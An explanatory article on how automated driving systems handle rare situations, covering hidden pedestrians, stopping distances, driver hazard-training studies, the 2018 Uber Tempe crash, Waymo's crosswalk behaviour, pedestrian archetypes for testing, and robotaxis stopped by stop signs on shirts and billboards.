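# Rare Situations in Autonomous Driving: Anticipating Hidden Road Users and Unusual Human Behaviour

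## Rare situations, learned driving systems, and the difference between anticipating and reacting

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that does the whole driving task without a human driver, within set limits such as a mapped city area. Robotaxi companies run such systems in cities in the United States and China. The systems handle routine traffic with little trouble but still fail in situations that any one car seldom encounters. In many of these situations, the right response depends on what a person is about to do.

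A car is travelling at 30 mph along a residential street with parked cars on both sides when a ball rolls out between two of them. No child is in sight, but a careful driver brakes because children run after balls. A moment later, a child runs out.

The ball is a cue, a visible sign that an unseen or future hazard is more likely. The parked cars cause occlusion, meaning they hide the child from the driver or the car's sensors. Braking for the ball is anticipation, a change of speed or position before the hazard is visible or certain. The exposure time is the moment the child first becomes visible, and braking that starts only then is reaction. The reaction window is the time between exposure and the collision that would follow if the car did nothing.

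Many cues are weaker than a ball, such as a school at drop-off time or a line of parked cars with nothing else visible. A car that anticipates and a car that reacts may both stop in time, so an evaluator has to look at their speed and position before the exposure time to tell them apart.

Engineers call such a scene an edge case, meaning a rare situation that a system may handle badly because developers rarely or never encountered it. The long tail is the whole collection of these situations, which are individually rare but together common enough to matter for safety. *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) quotes a definition under which a situation stops being an edge case once engineers have found it and dealt with it, an odd consequence that the definition's originators accept. New things on the road also count, as electric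 scooters did when they first appeared. The review separates edge cases of perception, such as an object that the software mislabels, from edge cases of trajectory, which concern prediction, planning and control. The ball scene belongs mainly to the second group, because even a perfect camera cannot show the hidden child.

### Speed and stopping distance

How much anticipation is worth follows from the distance a car needs to stop:

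d = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here d is the distance in metres that the car travels from exposure until it stops, and v is its speed at exposure in metres per second. The response time t is the time in seconds from exposure until the brakes take hold, and a is the deceleration in metres per second squared, assumed constant. The first term is the distance the car covers at speed v before it brakes, and the second is the braking distance.

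For a hard stop, 8 m/s² is a usable value of a. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026), a test of driving models, uses it as the limit to identify collisions that no braking could have prevented. The one-second response time is a round number chosen for the example.

| Speed | v | v·t | v²/(2a) | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 8.94 m/s | 8.94 m | 5.00 m | 13.94 m |
| 30 mph | 13.41 m/s | 13.41 m | 11.24 m | 24.65 m |

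Suppose the child appears 14 metres ahead. The car at 20 mph stops just short. The car at 30 mph travels 13.4 metres before it starts braking and hits the child at about 29 mph. To stop in time from 30 mph, it would need to respond in about 0.2 seconds. Computers can respond faster than people, but reducing t does not shrink the braking term, which is larger on a wet road because a is smaller.

Slowing for the ball reduces both terms. It also gives the driver more time to react, since a car takes about 1.6 seconds to cover 14 metres at 20 mph and about one second at 30 mph. Even without slowing, a driver can move out from the parked cars to get a better view between them and see the child sooner. The driver has to take these steps before the child is visible, which was the difficulty in Santa Monica, where an automated car struck a child who had stepped out from behind a stopped car.

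### How human drivers learn to expect hidden hazards

Drivers have to learn this skill, and crash figures suggest how quickly they learn some of it. *Can novice drivers be trained to scan for information* (Fisher, Pollatsek and Pradhan, 2006) gives a rate of 10.3 fatal crashes per 100 million vehicle miles for American 16-year-olds, almost eight times the rate for drivers aged 45 to 64. Crash rates are highest in the first month with a licence, fall steeply for about six months and 1,000 miles, and then decline slowly for at least two years.

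Recklessness explains fewer young drivers' crashes than one might expect. In *Comparison of Trained and Untrained Novice Drivers' Gaze Behavior*, Pradhan, Pollatsek and Fisher cite a review of 2,000 police reports on crashes of drivers aged 16 to 19. The reviewers inferred that the driver had failed to search ahead, to the side or to the rear in 43% of the crashes. Speeds above 70 mph played a part in only 1% of the crashes among 16- and 17-year-olds.

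The same research group at the University of Massachusetts tracked where 72 people looked as they drove a simulator made of a real car body and three screens. *The Use of Eye Movements to Evaluate the Effects of Driver Age* (Pradhan, Hammel and colleagues, 2003) compared 24 novices aged 16 or 17, 24 experienced drivers aged 19 to 29, and 24 drivers aged 60 to 75. Each drove through 16 risky scenes separated by stretches of easy road. In one scene, a truck parked just before a pedestrian crossing hid anyone who might be stepping out in front of it, and the researchers scored whether the driver looked at the truck's front edge. No pedestrian stepped out, and no hazard appeared in the other scenes either, because drivers who had met one would have become watchful everywhere.

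Only 9.5% of the novices did, against 28.6% of the younger experienced drivers and 57.1% of the older ones. Across a fuller set of 16 measures from the study, the averages were 35.1%, 50.3% and 66.2%, so even experienced drivers missed many of the places danger could have come from. The older group scored highest, but its fatality rate was close to that of drivers in their early twenties, and the researchers suggest that the extra looking makes up for slower responses and poorer sight.

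Short lessons change where drivers look. In the later study by Pradhan and colleagues, learners worked through ten road diagrams on a computer and marked the areas that could hide something. In the simulator afterwards, the 11 trained drivers looked at the risky places 53.2% of the time and the 11 untrained drivers 29.6%. The trained drivers looked selectively, glancing right in 57.4% of the risky scenes that called for it and in 24.7% of comparable stretches without risk. Untrained drivers were also selective (37.1% against 18.2%), and with groups so small, the evidence that training made drivers more selective is weak.

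The effect of training carries over to real roads. *Can Young Drivers Learn to Anticipate Hidden Hazards*, by Samuel, Zafian and colleagues, cites earlier field work in which novices anticipated 38% of hazards without training and 62% up to a year after training, compared with 82% for experienced drivers. The paper's own simulator study compared 24 young drivers who had used a newer training program with 24 who had used a dummy program. On hidden hazards, the trained group scored 73% and the dummy group 47%, a gap twice as large as for visible hazards. In five scenes the program had not covered, the scores were 80% and 46%. The insurer State Farm developed the program and paid for the study.

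Drivers who glance towards a hazard may still crash, but Samuel and colleagues cite earlier work that found fewer crashes after such training. A randomised trial in Pennsylvania should give firmer evidence. Its protocol, *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training*, assigns 333 learners to online hazard training, 333 to professional lessons on the road and 333 to an unrelated course, and follows their crashes for six months after they get their licences.

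An automated car's cameras and laser scanners cover all directions at once, so it does not need to learn where to look. It could still learn from experienced drivers to associate a truck at a crossing with a person who may be behind it. *Self-explaining roads*, a review of visual perception in traffic, attributes this association to regularities that people absorb as they drive. Novices look at whatever stands out, while experienced drivers also look at inconspicuous places that matter.

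### Modular and end-to-end systems

Whether a machine can represent that link depends in part on how its makers divide up the work. The older design is modular, and Kapse (2026) describes its usual order in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*. Sensors record the scene, and perception turns the recordings into objects, lanes and signals. Prediction estimates where other road users will go. Planning software, called the planner, then chooses the car's path and speed, and control carries out the plan through steering, throttle and brakes.

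Engineers can inspect each stage and trace a fault to its source, but each stage receives only what the previous one passes on. An object detector typically outputs a label and a box, so the ball might reach the prediction stage as a small object moving left at two metres per second. The prediction stage extends the ball's path across the road, and the planner steers round it or waits for it to clear. The planner doesn't account for the child because no module has listed one. *Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Song, Hu and colleagues, finds the same weakness in methods that detect objects, track them and extrapolate their motion, which struggle when something blocks the view.

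Engineers can write a rule that has the car treat every obstacle as if it hid a pedestrian, but they must then decide how slowly the car should pass a mile of parked vans. A car that crawled past every van would be of little use, so the rule must also account for when a child is likely to be there.

An end-to-end model replaces the chain with a single network that takes in sensor data and puts out a path or control commands. An early example is ALVINN, a 1989 research vehicle whose network used 29 hidden units to turn a camera image of 30 by 32 points and a coarse laser image into a steering direction. Because the scene is not reduced to a list of boxes, the network can in principle use any pattern in the image, including a ball with no child in sight. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) lists such indirect reasoning among the advantages of the design. However, a wrong decision is hard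 to trace to a cause. The term "learned driving system" covers both end-to-end models and modular systems that learn perception, prediction or planning from data rather than follow hand-written rules for it.

Developers train these networks in two main ways. In imitation learning, the model adjusts its parameters until its output is close to what human drivers did in recordings. In reinforcement learning, the model acts, usually in a simulator, and adjusts its parameters to increase a numerical reward, for example one that adds points for progress and subtracts them for a collision. Many projects start with imitation learning and then refine the model with reinforcement learning.

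Two recent families of learned driving systems start from networks already trained on large amounts of general material. One, the vision-language-action model (VLA), builds on a model of images and text. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) writes it as a = H(F(x)). The input x contains camera images, the car's speed and perhaps an instruction in words. F is the image-and-text model, and H is an added part that turns its output into an action a, commonly a series of points that the car should reach over the next few seconds. Some VLAs also write out a reason for the plan. In the variant the survey calls dual-system, the large model gives slower, general guidance and a separate planner works out the path.

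A world-action model instead builds on a video generator, a network trained to predict how a video of a scene continues. Developers retrain it to produce the car's path as well. Designs differ in how much of the future they generate while driving. *SimWAM* (2026) predicts future video only during training, while *WA-JEPA* (2026) predicts compressed features of the coming scene together with the path.

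A teenager improves within 1,000 miles without needing a collision to learn from, probably partly because she knew about children and balls long before she drove. Text and video from outside driving contain that knowledge, and the hope behind both families is that systems can learn it there and apply it on the road. Theodoridis and colleagues say the main motivation for using VLAs is their inherited ability to reason and generalise. They add that most driving benchmarks consist of uneventful scenes and so cannot test whether the hope is justified.

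### Why ordinary driving teaches little about rare events

Driving data contain few examples of rare events. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that even a large dataset helps less than one might expect from its size, because networks learn from averages.

Training improves a score averaged over the data. At each step, the program draws a batch of samples, computes each one's gradient (the change in parameters that would improve its score fastest), and moves the parameters along the average gradient. Liu and Feng divide the samples into ordinary driving, whose gradients average to zero with respect to safety, and critical events, which make up a small share ρ of the samples and provide all the information about safety. They prove that the average gradient then has at least 1/ρ times the variance it would have if the ordinary samples contributed nothing.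 If ρ is one in a million, the variance is at least a million times as large, and a batch of 1,000 samples would contain no critical event 999 times out of 1,000.

The proof assumes that individual gradients are about equally large in both groups. Liu and Feng defend this mainly for the start of training, when the parameters are still random, so the factor is probably smaller later on, though the direction of the effect is hard to dispute. They also point out that collecting crashes is not enough, because the model must also be trained on near misses in which the driver did the right thing.

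Developers can change which errors they average during training. *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (2019) uses conditional value-at-risk, a measure of risk from finance, to update the network only on the samples with the largest errors in each batch. The resulting model drove more safely in rare events but performed somewhat worse in common ones.

That remedy depends on the rare event producing a large error, but a model that fails to anticipate usually makes only a small one. Suppose a careful driver passes a school gate at 25 mph when she would otherwise have driven at 30. After two seconds, her car is about 4.5 metres behind where it would have been. A model that ignores the school is therefore wrong by about 4.5 metres, similar to the error from a slightly late start at a green light. No child appears, so the log contains no record of danger and nothing to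 show that this small error matters more than others.

The log also does not record why she slowed. It holds only images and a speed curve. If a car ahead had its brake lights on, a model may learn to link the slowing to those lights, which fits the data equally well, and then fail to slow when the road ahead is empty. Researchers call this causal confusion. Hu and colleagues list it as a weakness of imitation learning in rare events, alongside distribution shift, in which the model receives inputs unlike its training data. The two problems can compound. A car that enters the street too fast may soon be in a position from which no careful driver in the logs had to recover.

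Reinforcement learning in a simulator can penalize a collision even if no human driving log contains one. But someone has to add hidden children to the simulation, often enough for the car to learn from them but not so often that it learns to crawl everywhere. If they appear only as often as in real life, penalties are so rare that Liu and Feng's variance problem returns.

### How many miles a test needs

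Rarity hampers testing as much as training. Let p be the probability that a system fails in a given situation, and suppose that encounters with that situation are independent. The chance of n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n such encounters, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. For small p, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

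To show a failure rate below 1%, a developer needs about 300 encounters without a failure. If a car meets the situation once in 100,000 miles, that takes 30 million miles. If one failure occurs, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of encounters, so the developer needs about 470 encounters, or 47 million miles. The calculation assumes that the software stays the same throughout, but software rarely goes unchanged for that long.

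A 1% failure rate may still be too high, because there are many kinds of rare situation. If there were a thousand, each met once in 100,000 miles, a car would meet one of them about every 100 miles, and a system that failed in 1% of them would fail about once every 10,000 miles. Most such failures would end without injury. Liu and Feng put the human rate of fatal events at about one per 100 million miles, so by the same rule a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without one to show that it does at least as well.

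### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Evaluators therefore usually stage rare events on a track, build them in a simulator, or search large archives of recordings for real examples, rather than wait to encounter them on the road. Several groups have published such real examples as datasets of rare scenes. What evaluators can learn from a rare event depends on whether the car's choices affect what happens next.

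An open-loop test gives the model a recording and compares its plan with what the human driver did, or checks the plan for collisions with the recorded road users, without carrying the plan out. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the plan, and the model has to plan again from what the sensors detect at the new position. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) describes open-loop evaluation as using real recordings of expert driving and closed-loop evaluation as taking place in simulation. A test with a real car and a dummy pedestrian on a test track is also closed-loop.

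The difference between open-loop and closed-loop testing matters a lot for measuring anticipation. Suppose the human in a recording passed the parked cars at 30 mph and nothing happened. A model that slows to 20 mph gets a worse open-loop score if the score is based on distance from the human's path. If a child did run out and the test begins at that moment, every model starts at the human's speed, so a model that would have arrived more slowly gets no credit for it. In a closed-loop test, the model controls the car's speed as it approaches the child's hiding place, so slowing down early affects the result.

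Simulation has its own difficulties, because simulated pedestrians must move like real ones and the images must be realistic enough for a network trained on real camera images. Theodoridis and colleagues chose recorded scenes over CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, because a model trained on photographs may fail on synthetic images even when it has not misjudged the hazard.

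## Pedestrians in plain view whose next move was misread

A car can also misjudge where a person in full view will go next. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car operated by the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit road. Nothing hid her from the car. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away.

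### The Tempe crash

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with an ADS it was still developing, and employed an operator to sit in the driver's seat and take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives a second-by-second record of the crash.

The software labelled each object as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other", and usually assigned it a goal based on that label. For example, it could assign a bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of riding along that lane. It used the goal and the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history, to generate several possible paths. The car was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane, and the woman was walking towards that lane from the left.

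| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
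| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency, withholds braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert, starts a gentle slowdown |

Most of these predictions make sense for the label. Vehicles and bicycles in a lane usually travel along it, and software that cannot identify an object has little basis for predicting where it will go. But the woman was walking across the lanes the whole time, and a few seconds of earlier positions would have shown it. The software discarded those positions whenever her label changed. Uber's engineers may have chosen this rule to avoid joining the tracks of two different objects, and it does little harm while labels are stable. The woman's label kept changing, so the software repeatedly treated her as a new object.

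Labelling the person correctly would have solved only part of the problem, because the software did not give pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could still predict such a crossing from her velocity, but only if it had detected her continuously and labelled her a pedestrian throughout. Without a crossing goal, the prediction depended on her tracking history, which the software erased each time it changed her label.

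When the car was 74 metres away, 3.9 seconds before impact, steady braking at about 2.7 m/s², a third of the deceleration in a hard stop, would have stopped it in time. By the time the software detected an emergency, the car was about 22 metres away and would have had to brake at more than 8 m/s² to stop in time, but Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s².

The software withheld braking for one second in an emergency of this kind. Uber feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily, and the delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. But the operator got no alert when the delay began. If braking at 7 m/s² could still prevent a collision after the delay, the car would brake that hard. Otherwise it would only sound an alert and slow gently, because Uber relied on the operator in such cases.

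Braking at 7 m/s² from the moment of detection would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph. However, Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s³, so removing the one-second delay alone would only have cut the impact speed to roughly 30 to 35 mph.

The operator was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped the car by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of entering the straight section of road. Volvo's emergency braking might also have prevented the death, but Uber had switched it off because Volvo's radar could interfere with Uber's, and because the brakes could not prioritize commands from two systems. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk with its system on, assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph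 in the other three.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. It also cited the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Many of the design choices had a reasonable purpose, but Uber defended several of them on the grounds that an operator was in the car. It had cut the number of people in each car from two to one a few months before the crash.

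After the crash, Uber changed its software to consider that pedestrians might cross anywhere, to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed, and to brake without the earlier delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. The engineers had just studied this crash, so the simulation shows that they fixed this fault but gives little evidence of how the software would handle a different one.

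Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training covered such crossings. The combination of such a crossing, a bicycle and a label that the software kept changing was unusual, and a developer who counts rare situations one feature at a time would miss it.

### Judging who will cross at a crosswalk

A person at the kerb by a crosswalk may be about to cross or may be waiting for a friend. A car that stopped for everyone near a kerb would hold up traffic.

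In late 2024, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, tested whether Waymo's robotaxis would stop for him at a marked crosswalk he regularly used in San Francisco. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, he took one step off the kerb and stopped, repeating this more than 20 times, and about three in ten cars stopped for him. Crossing with a second person or in lighter traffic helped only sometimes, but the cars did stop when he darted into the road.

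*Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that, within a week, one man filmed more than a dozen Waymo cars failing to yield. The sample is small: if six cars in 20 stopped, the 95% confidence interval for the true share that stop runs from about 12% to 54%, even if the attempts are treated as independent. Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk* points out that many human drivers on the same 35 mph road did not stop either. The test therefore shows that Waymo's cars often failed to yield there, but not that they did worse than human drivers.

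Waymo replied that its cars look for signs that a pedestrian intends to cross, including forward motion, and consider the speed and closeness of other vehicles. A car might not stop if the vehicles beside it do not yield. The company did not admit breaking the law but acknowledged room for improvement. Fowler objected that California law requires cars to stop for anyone in a crosswalk, whatever their software predicts. Phil Koopman, who studies automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, agreed with him and suggested that robotaxis could encourage other drivers to yield by stopping conspicuously.

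Waymo's reply shows how a car's prediction can help make itself come true. A cautious pedestrian puts one foot on the road and waits for proof that the car will stop. Because he isn't moving forward, the car predicts that he is less likely to cross and keeps going, so he stays where he is. The prediction turns out to be correct, and the log contains no collision or hard braking. A developer who scored only how accurate the predictions were would count this as a success, even though it was the pedestrian's turn to go.

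The car also has to decide early whether to stop. At 35 mph, with a one-second response time, it needs about 31 metres to stop if it brakes hard and about 56 metres if it brakes at a more comfortable 3 m/s². It must therefore decide between two and three and a half seconds before it would reach the crosswalk, when the pedestrian may have taken only one step.

Since Fowler's test, Waymo has made its cars less deferential. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, as saying the company wanted them to be "confidently assertive". Ludwick said that overly passive cars disrupted traffic and that the change was necessary to expand in San Francisco. One man told Bindley that a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front. Waymo claimed that its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious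 injuries than human drivers, but the figure excludes cases where pedestrians gave way.

*Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a more serious dispute, about a two-year-old who fell while crossing a San Francisco street with her father in August 2026. The father says the robotaxi stopped within 13 feet (four metres) of her and nearly ran her over, while Waymo says it would not have hit her. The distance is not enough to settle the matter without a record of the car's speed before she fell.

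Yielding to a pedestrian can also lead to a rear-end collision. *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026) reports that a human driver ran into the back of a Waymo that, according to the company, was yielding to a pedestrian. The human driver received a citation for following too closely.

None of these accounts repeats Fowler's count, so they do not show whether Waymo's cars now stop more or less often at his crosswalk.

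### How an unlikely path drops out of the plan

Wang (2026), in *Modelling Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction for Autonomous Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, contrasts the two broad ways to forecast what a pedestrian will do, mechanistic models and learned models. Mechanistic models describe how a person decides, so they are easy to interpret, but they work poorly in complex surroundings. Learned models predict more accurately.

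A learned model typically predicts several paths for each person and assigns each a probability. A single best guess would be misleading, because averaging "waits at the kerb" and "walks across" would put the person in the middle of the lane. Uber's software also generated several paths, but none of them led across the road.

Suppose a prediction model gives a woman at the kerb a 90% chance of staying there, an 8% chance of walking along the pavement and a 2% chance of stepping into the road. Such models usually output only a few paths and are trained to cover what people commonly do, so the model may send the planner two versions of her walking along the pavement and none of her stepping into the road.

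If the path does reach the planner, the planner may ignore it because its probability is below some threshold. Engineers have good reason to set such thresholds, because a car that stopped for every possible path would hardly move. On a street with 30 people at the kerb, each with an independent 2% chance of stepping out, the chance that at least one will do so is about 45%.

A planner can instead weigh probability against harm. If hitting someone counts as 1,000 times as bad as slowing down, a 2% chance gives an expected harm of 20, compared with 1 for slowing down, so the car slows. If the model's estimate is 0.02%, the expected harm is 0.2, so the car keeps its speed. The decision depends on whether the model can tell these small probabilities apart. By the rule of three, showing that the true rate is below 0.02% would require observing about 15,000 people in similar circumstances without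 any of them stepping out.

While the car can still stop before the woman's possible path, the planner can wait for more evidence without penalty. Slowing from 30 mph to 20 mph lets the car watch her for another 11 metres before it can no longer stop in time, and she may start walking or turn away while it does. Slowing delays the car less than stopping for every unlikely path, but the planner will choose to slow only if her path is still on its list of possibilities.

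### Pedestrians who learn what the car will do

Pedestrians also predict what cars will do, and they may behave differently once they know how automated cars respond. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to analyse yielding at crosswalks. It compares yielding to the game of chicken, in which each side would rather go first but both do badly if neither gives way. With human drivers, social norms help decide who yields. Drivers are more likely to yield when heavy traffic or unpredictable tourists are already slowing them, according to Scientific American's account of the paper.

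A simplified version of the pedestrian's choice fits in one line:

(1 − q)·T > q·L

Here q is the chance that the car will not stop for a pedestrian who steps out, T is the value of the time she saves by going now, and L is the harm she suffers if it hits her. Stepping out is worthwhile only if the inequality holds. If L is a million times T, q has to be below about one in a million, so even a slight chance that the driver is distracted or drunk keeps a careful person on the kerb.

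A reliably cautious automated car brings q close to zero, so stepping out is always the pedestrian's better choice. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) imagined Manhattan, San Francisco and downtown Phoenix in gridlock in 2050. UC Santa Cruz, where Millard-Ball worked, summarised the paper's result by saying that pedestrians could act "with impunity", which might make neighbourhoods better for walking but would put automated cars at a disadvantage in city traffic.

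The argument holds only if pedestrians can tell which cars are automated. According to The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell*, Millard-Ball expected people to wait while automated cars were still new, because they would be unsure which cars these were. Little of that doubt remains for robotaxis. Waymo's cars have conspicuous sensors, and the San Franciscans Bindley interviewed recognised them at once.

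His other assumption, that automated cars will always give way, has held up less well. By Fowler's count, the car had about a 70% chance of not stopping for a pedestrian who put one foot on the road and waited, but it did stop for pedestrians who darted out. People learn from such a car to dart out rather than wait, which makes it less safe than a car that yields in both cases. Darting out is also dangerous because a car at 35 mph cannot stop in time for someone who does it ten metres ahead.

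Ludwick's explanation supports Millard-Ball on one point, since Waymo found that passive cars fared badly in busy streets. But the company responded by changing the cars. If pedestrians start to exploit the cars' caution, a developer can make the cars less predictable to them or quicker to go. A pedestrian who has learned to rely on the older behaviour then faces a higher q than she expects.

Evidence that people already exploit robotaxis is thin. Changing Lanes' commentary *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* claims that pedestrians, cyclists and drivers in Phoenix are beginning to learn that automated cars will yield even when they have right of way, but it offers no measurements. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) uses real encounters from the Argoverse 2 driving dataset to model how pedestrians avoid being hit by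 automated and human-driven cars. It does not directly test Millard-Ball's claim, which is about the earlier decision to step out. A direct test would be to film one crosswalk for several months and compare how often people step out in front of each kind of car at the same distance and speed.

### Turning unusual walkers into test models

Testing a car against such behaviour requires simulated pedestrians that vary in how they behave. Simulations usually rely on scripted pedestrians, and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty* (2026) points out that these scripts leave out the differences between people. Whether someone crosses away from a crosswalk depends partly on personality, which a car cannot observe.

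The Pedestrian Archetypes project tries to supply that variety. An archetype is a type of pedestrian defined by behaviours that tend to occur together. The first 12 included the Distracted, the Indecisive, the Jaywalker, the Kid and the Flash, who sprints through traffic. *Pedestrian Archetypes Extension* (Huang, Gaidhani and colleagues, 2026) added seven: the Con Artist (who stages a collision for money), the Foreigner, the Influencer, the Protester, the Confronted, the Pseudo Pedestrian (who moves on wheels) and the Street Vendor.

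The researchers watched dash-cam videos on YouTube of risky encounters, near misses and collisions. They tagged each visible action, such as running, pausing or retreating, and looked for combinations that the existing types did not cover. An action is essential to an archetype if it occurs in at least 40% of the examples, and optional if it occurs in 10% to 39%.

Grouping the actions matters because the same action can lead to different next moves. A person who steps back from the road may be indecisive, have just looked up from a phone, or be reacting to something else. An indecisive person may well step forward again. In one video, a skateboarder falls, the board rolls into traffic and he runs after it. A model that predicts each movement separately could treat the fall as the end of the crossing. A test based on the whole sequence would check whether the car predicts that he will follow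 the board.

So far, the project has produced descriptions and video examples. Huang and colleagues report no simulation or vehicle test that uses the new types. They also don't report how many videos each type is based on or how often annotators agreed. The number of videos matters because, under the 40% rule, two examples out of five would make an action essential, even though the true share could lie anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

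The choice of videos also shapes the archetypes. Three of the seven new ones include collision as a behaviour, although a collision depends on the driver as much as on the pedestrian. If a simulated Foreigner were certain to be hit, the simulation would be useless for testing whether a car can avoid him.

Some pedestrian behaviour is hard for people to predict too. *Pedestrian Archetypes*, the documentation for the PedAnalyze project, notes that annotators often disagree about whether a Wanderer, who drifts along or within the traffic lanes, is going to cross. A fair test of this behaviour could check whether the car slows enough to cope with either outcome, but it could not require the car to predict which one will happen.

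A simulator also needs details that tags do not provide, such as walking speeds, pause lengths and the distance at which a person reacts to a car. *HABIT* (Ramesh, Azer and Flohr, 2026) transfers recorded human motion into CARLA, where it can test a car's perception, prediction and planning together. Combining such motion with the archetypes would give test pedestrians realistic movement and recognisable habits. Developers would still have to find out how often each type appears on ordinary streets, which they cannot learn from videos that people upload because something went wrong.

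## Stop signs on shirts and people who direct traffic

Some people at the roadside give drivers orders, and an automated car has to determine which of them it must obey. In spring 2024, Jason Carr, an e-bike enthusiast in Arizona who makes online videos, found that he could stop Waymo's robotaxis by wearing a T-shirt printed with a stop sign.

### Carr's T-shirt videos

In the first video, according to CarScoops, Carr came out from behind parked cars and revealed the shirt to a robotaxi, which stopped. Viewers objected that the car might have stopped because a man seemed to be stepping into the road, not because of the shirt. Carr then repeated the test from the pavement. CarExpert reports that the cars stopped in three of four further tests and drove on when he walked away or hid the shirt. The results were less consistent at night, perhaps because a shirt reflects headlights less well than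 a real sign.

Carr stood on the pavement, which weakens the viewers' objection but doesn't fully answer it, since a car may also stop for a man standing at the kerb facing traffic. He could have checked this by standing in the same place and posture in a plain shirt, but neither outlet mentions such a comparison. Hiding the sign comes close to one because Carr was still there. However, he had to move to hide it, and the car may have been about to leave anyway.

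Three stops in four tries are also weak evidence of how often the shirt works. The 95% confidence interval for the true share of stops runs from about 19% to 99%, and viewers see only the attempts Carr chose to post. A video can't show what the car's software detected. Waymo could check its logs, but it did not immediately reply when CarScoops asked for comment.

Carr suspects that the software mistook him for a construction worker holding a stop sign. The cars' behaviour fits this explanation, because they reportedly waited until he or the sign had gone, as a driver does when a worker holds up a sign. At an ordinary stop sign, a car stops and then goes when the way is clear.

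*Watch A Waymo Driverless Robotaxi Get Pulled Over By The Police* (Dnistran, 2023) describes a parade in Phoenix at which an officer told a robotaxi to pull over and let an oncoming vehicle pass. The car pulled over but then froze briefly. In FOX 10 Phoenix's *Driverless Waymo car froze briefly during trip near Downtown Phoenix*, Waymo says it uses machine learning to prepare its cars for officers' hand signals and for construction workers holding stop signs. A system trained this way might well respond to a stop sign printed on a shirt.

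Nobody was hurt. *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona*, an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, classes the case as a hazard because people could exploit the trick to cause harm.

### Signs and people in advertisements

Unlike Carr, advertisers have apparently stopped cars without meaning to. In April 2021, a Tesla owner named Andy Weedman reported that his Model 3 kept braking on a stretch of road with no stop sign. Futurism's *Tesla Keeps “Slamming on the Brakes” When It Sees Stop Sign* says he noticed only after several drives that a billboard there showed a giant stop sign. He filmed the car slowing from 35 mph to a full stop in the road while using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that a human has to supervise. The car braked repeatedly at the same spot, which makes the billboard a likely cause, though the case is more than five years old.

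According to Futurism, the motoring site Jalopnik warns that the obvious remedy, training Tesla's software to ignore signs on billboards, might make it ignore some real signs as well.

Reports about pictures of people are weaker. In early 2026, John McDermid, a software expert at the University of York who advises the British government, said that a driverless vehicle had made an emergency stop for a bus advert showing life-size film actors. DM News' *Driverless Car Slams Brakes After Mistaking Bus Advert for Pedestrians* reports no injuries and names no company. Other outlets added details when they retold the story. Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Panic-Stopped at a Bus Ad* names Waymo in its headline, but notes in the text that McDermid gave neither the company nor the date. Antena 3's *O mașină fără șofer a frânat brusc*, a Romanian report, places the event in London. The advertised film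 came out in 2015, so the vehicle may have been an early prototype.

Sydney radio host Ben Fordham made a similar claim on his show, saying that Teslas on Autopilot were braking for his face on the backs of buses. B&T's *Tesla Autopilot Amusingly Confuses Ben Fordham’s Bus Poster Ad As Real Pedestrian* repeats his account.

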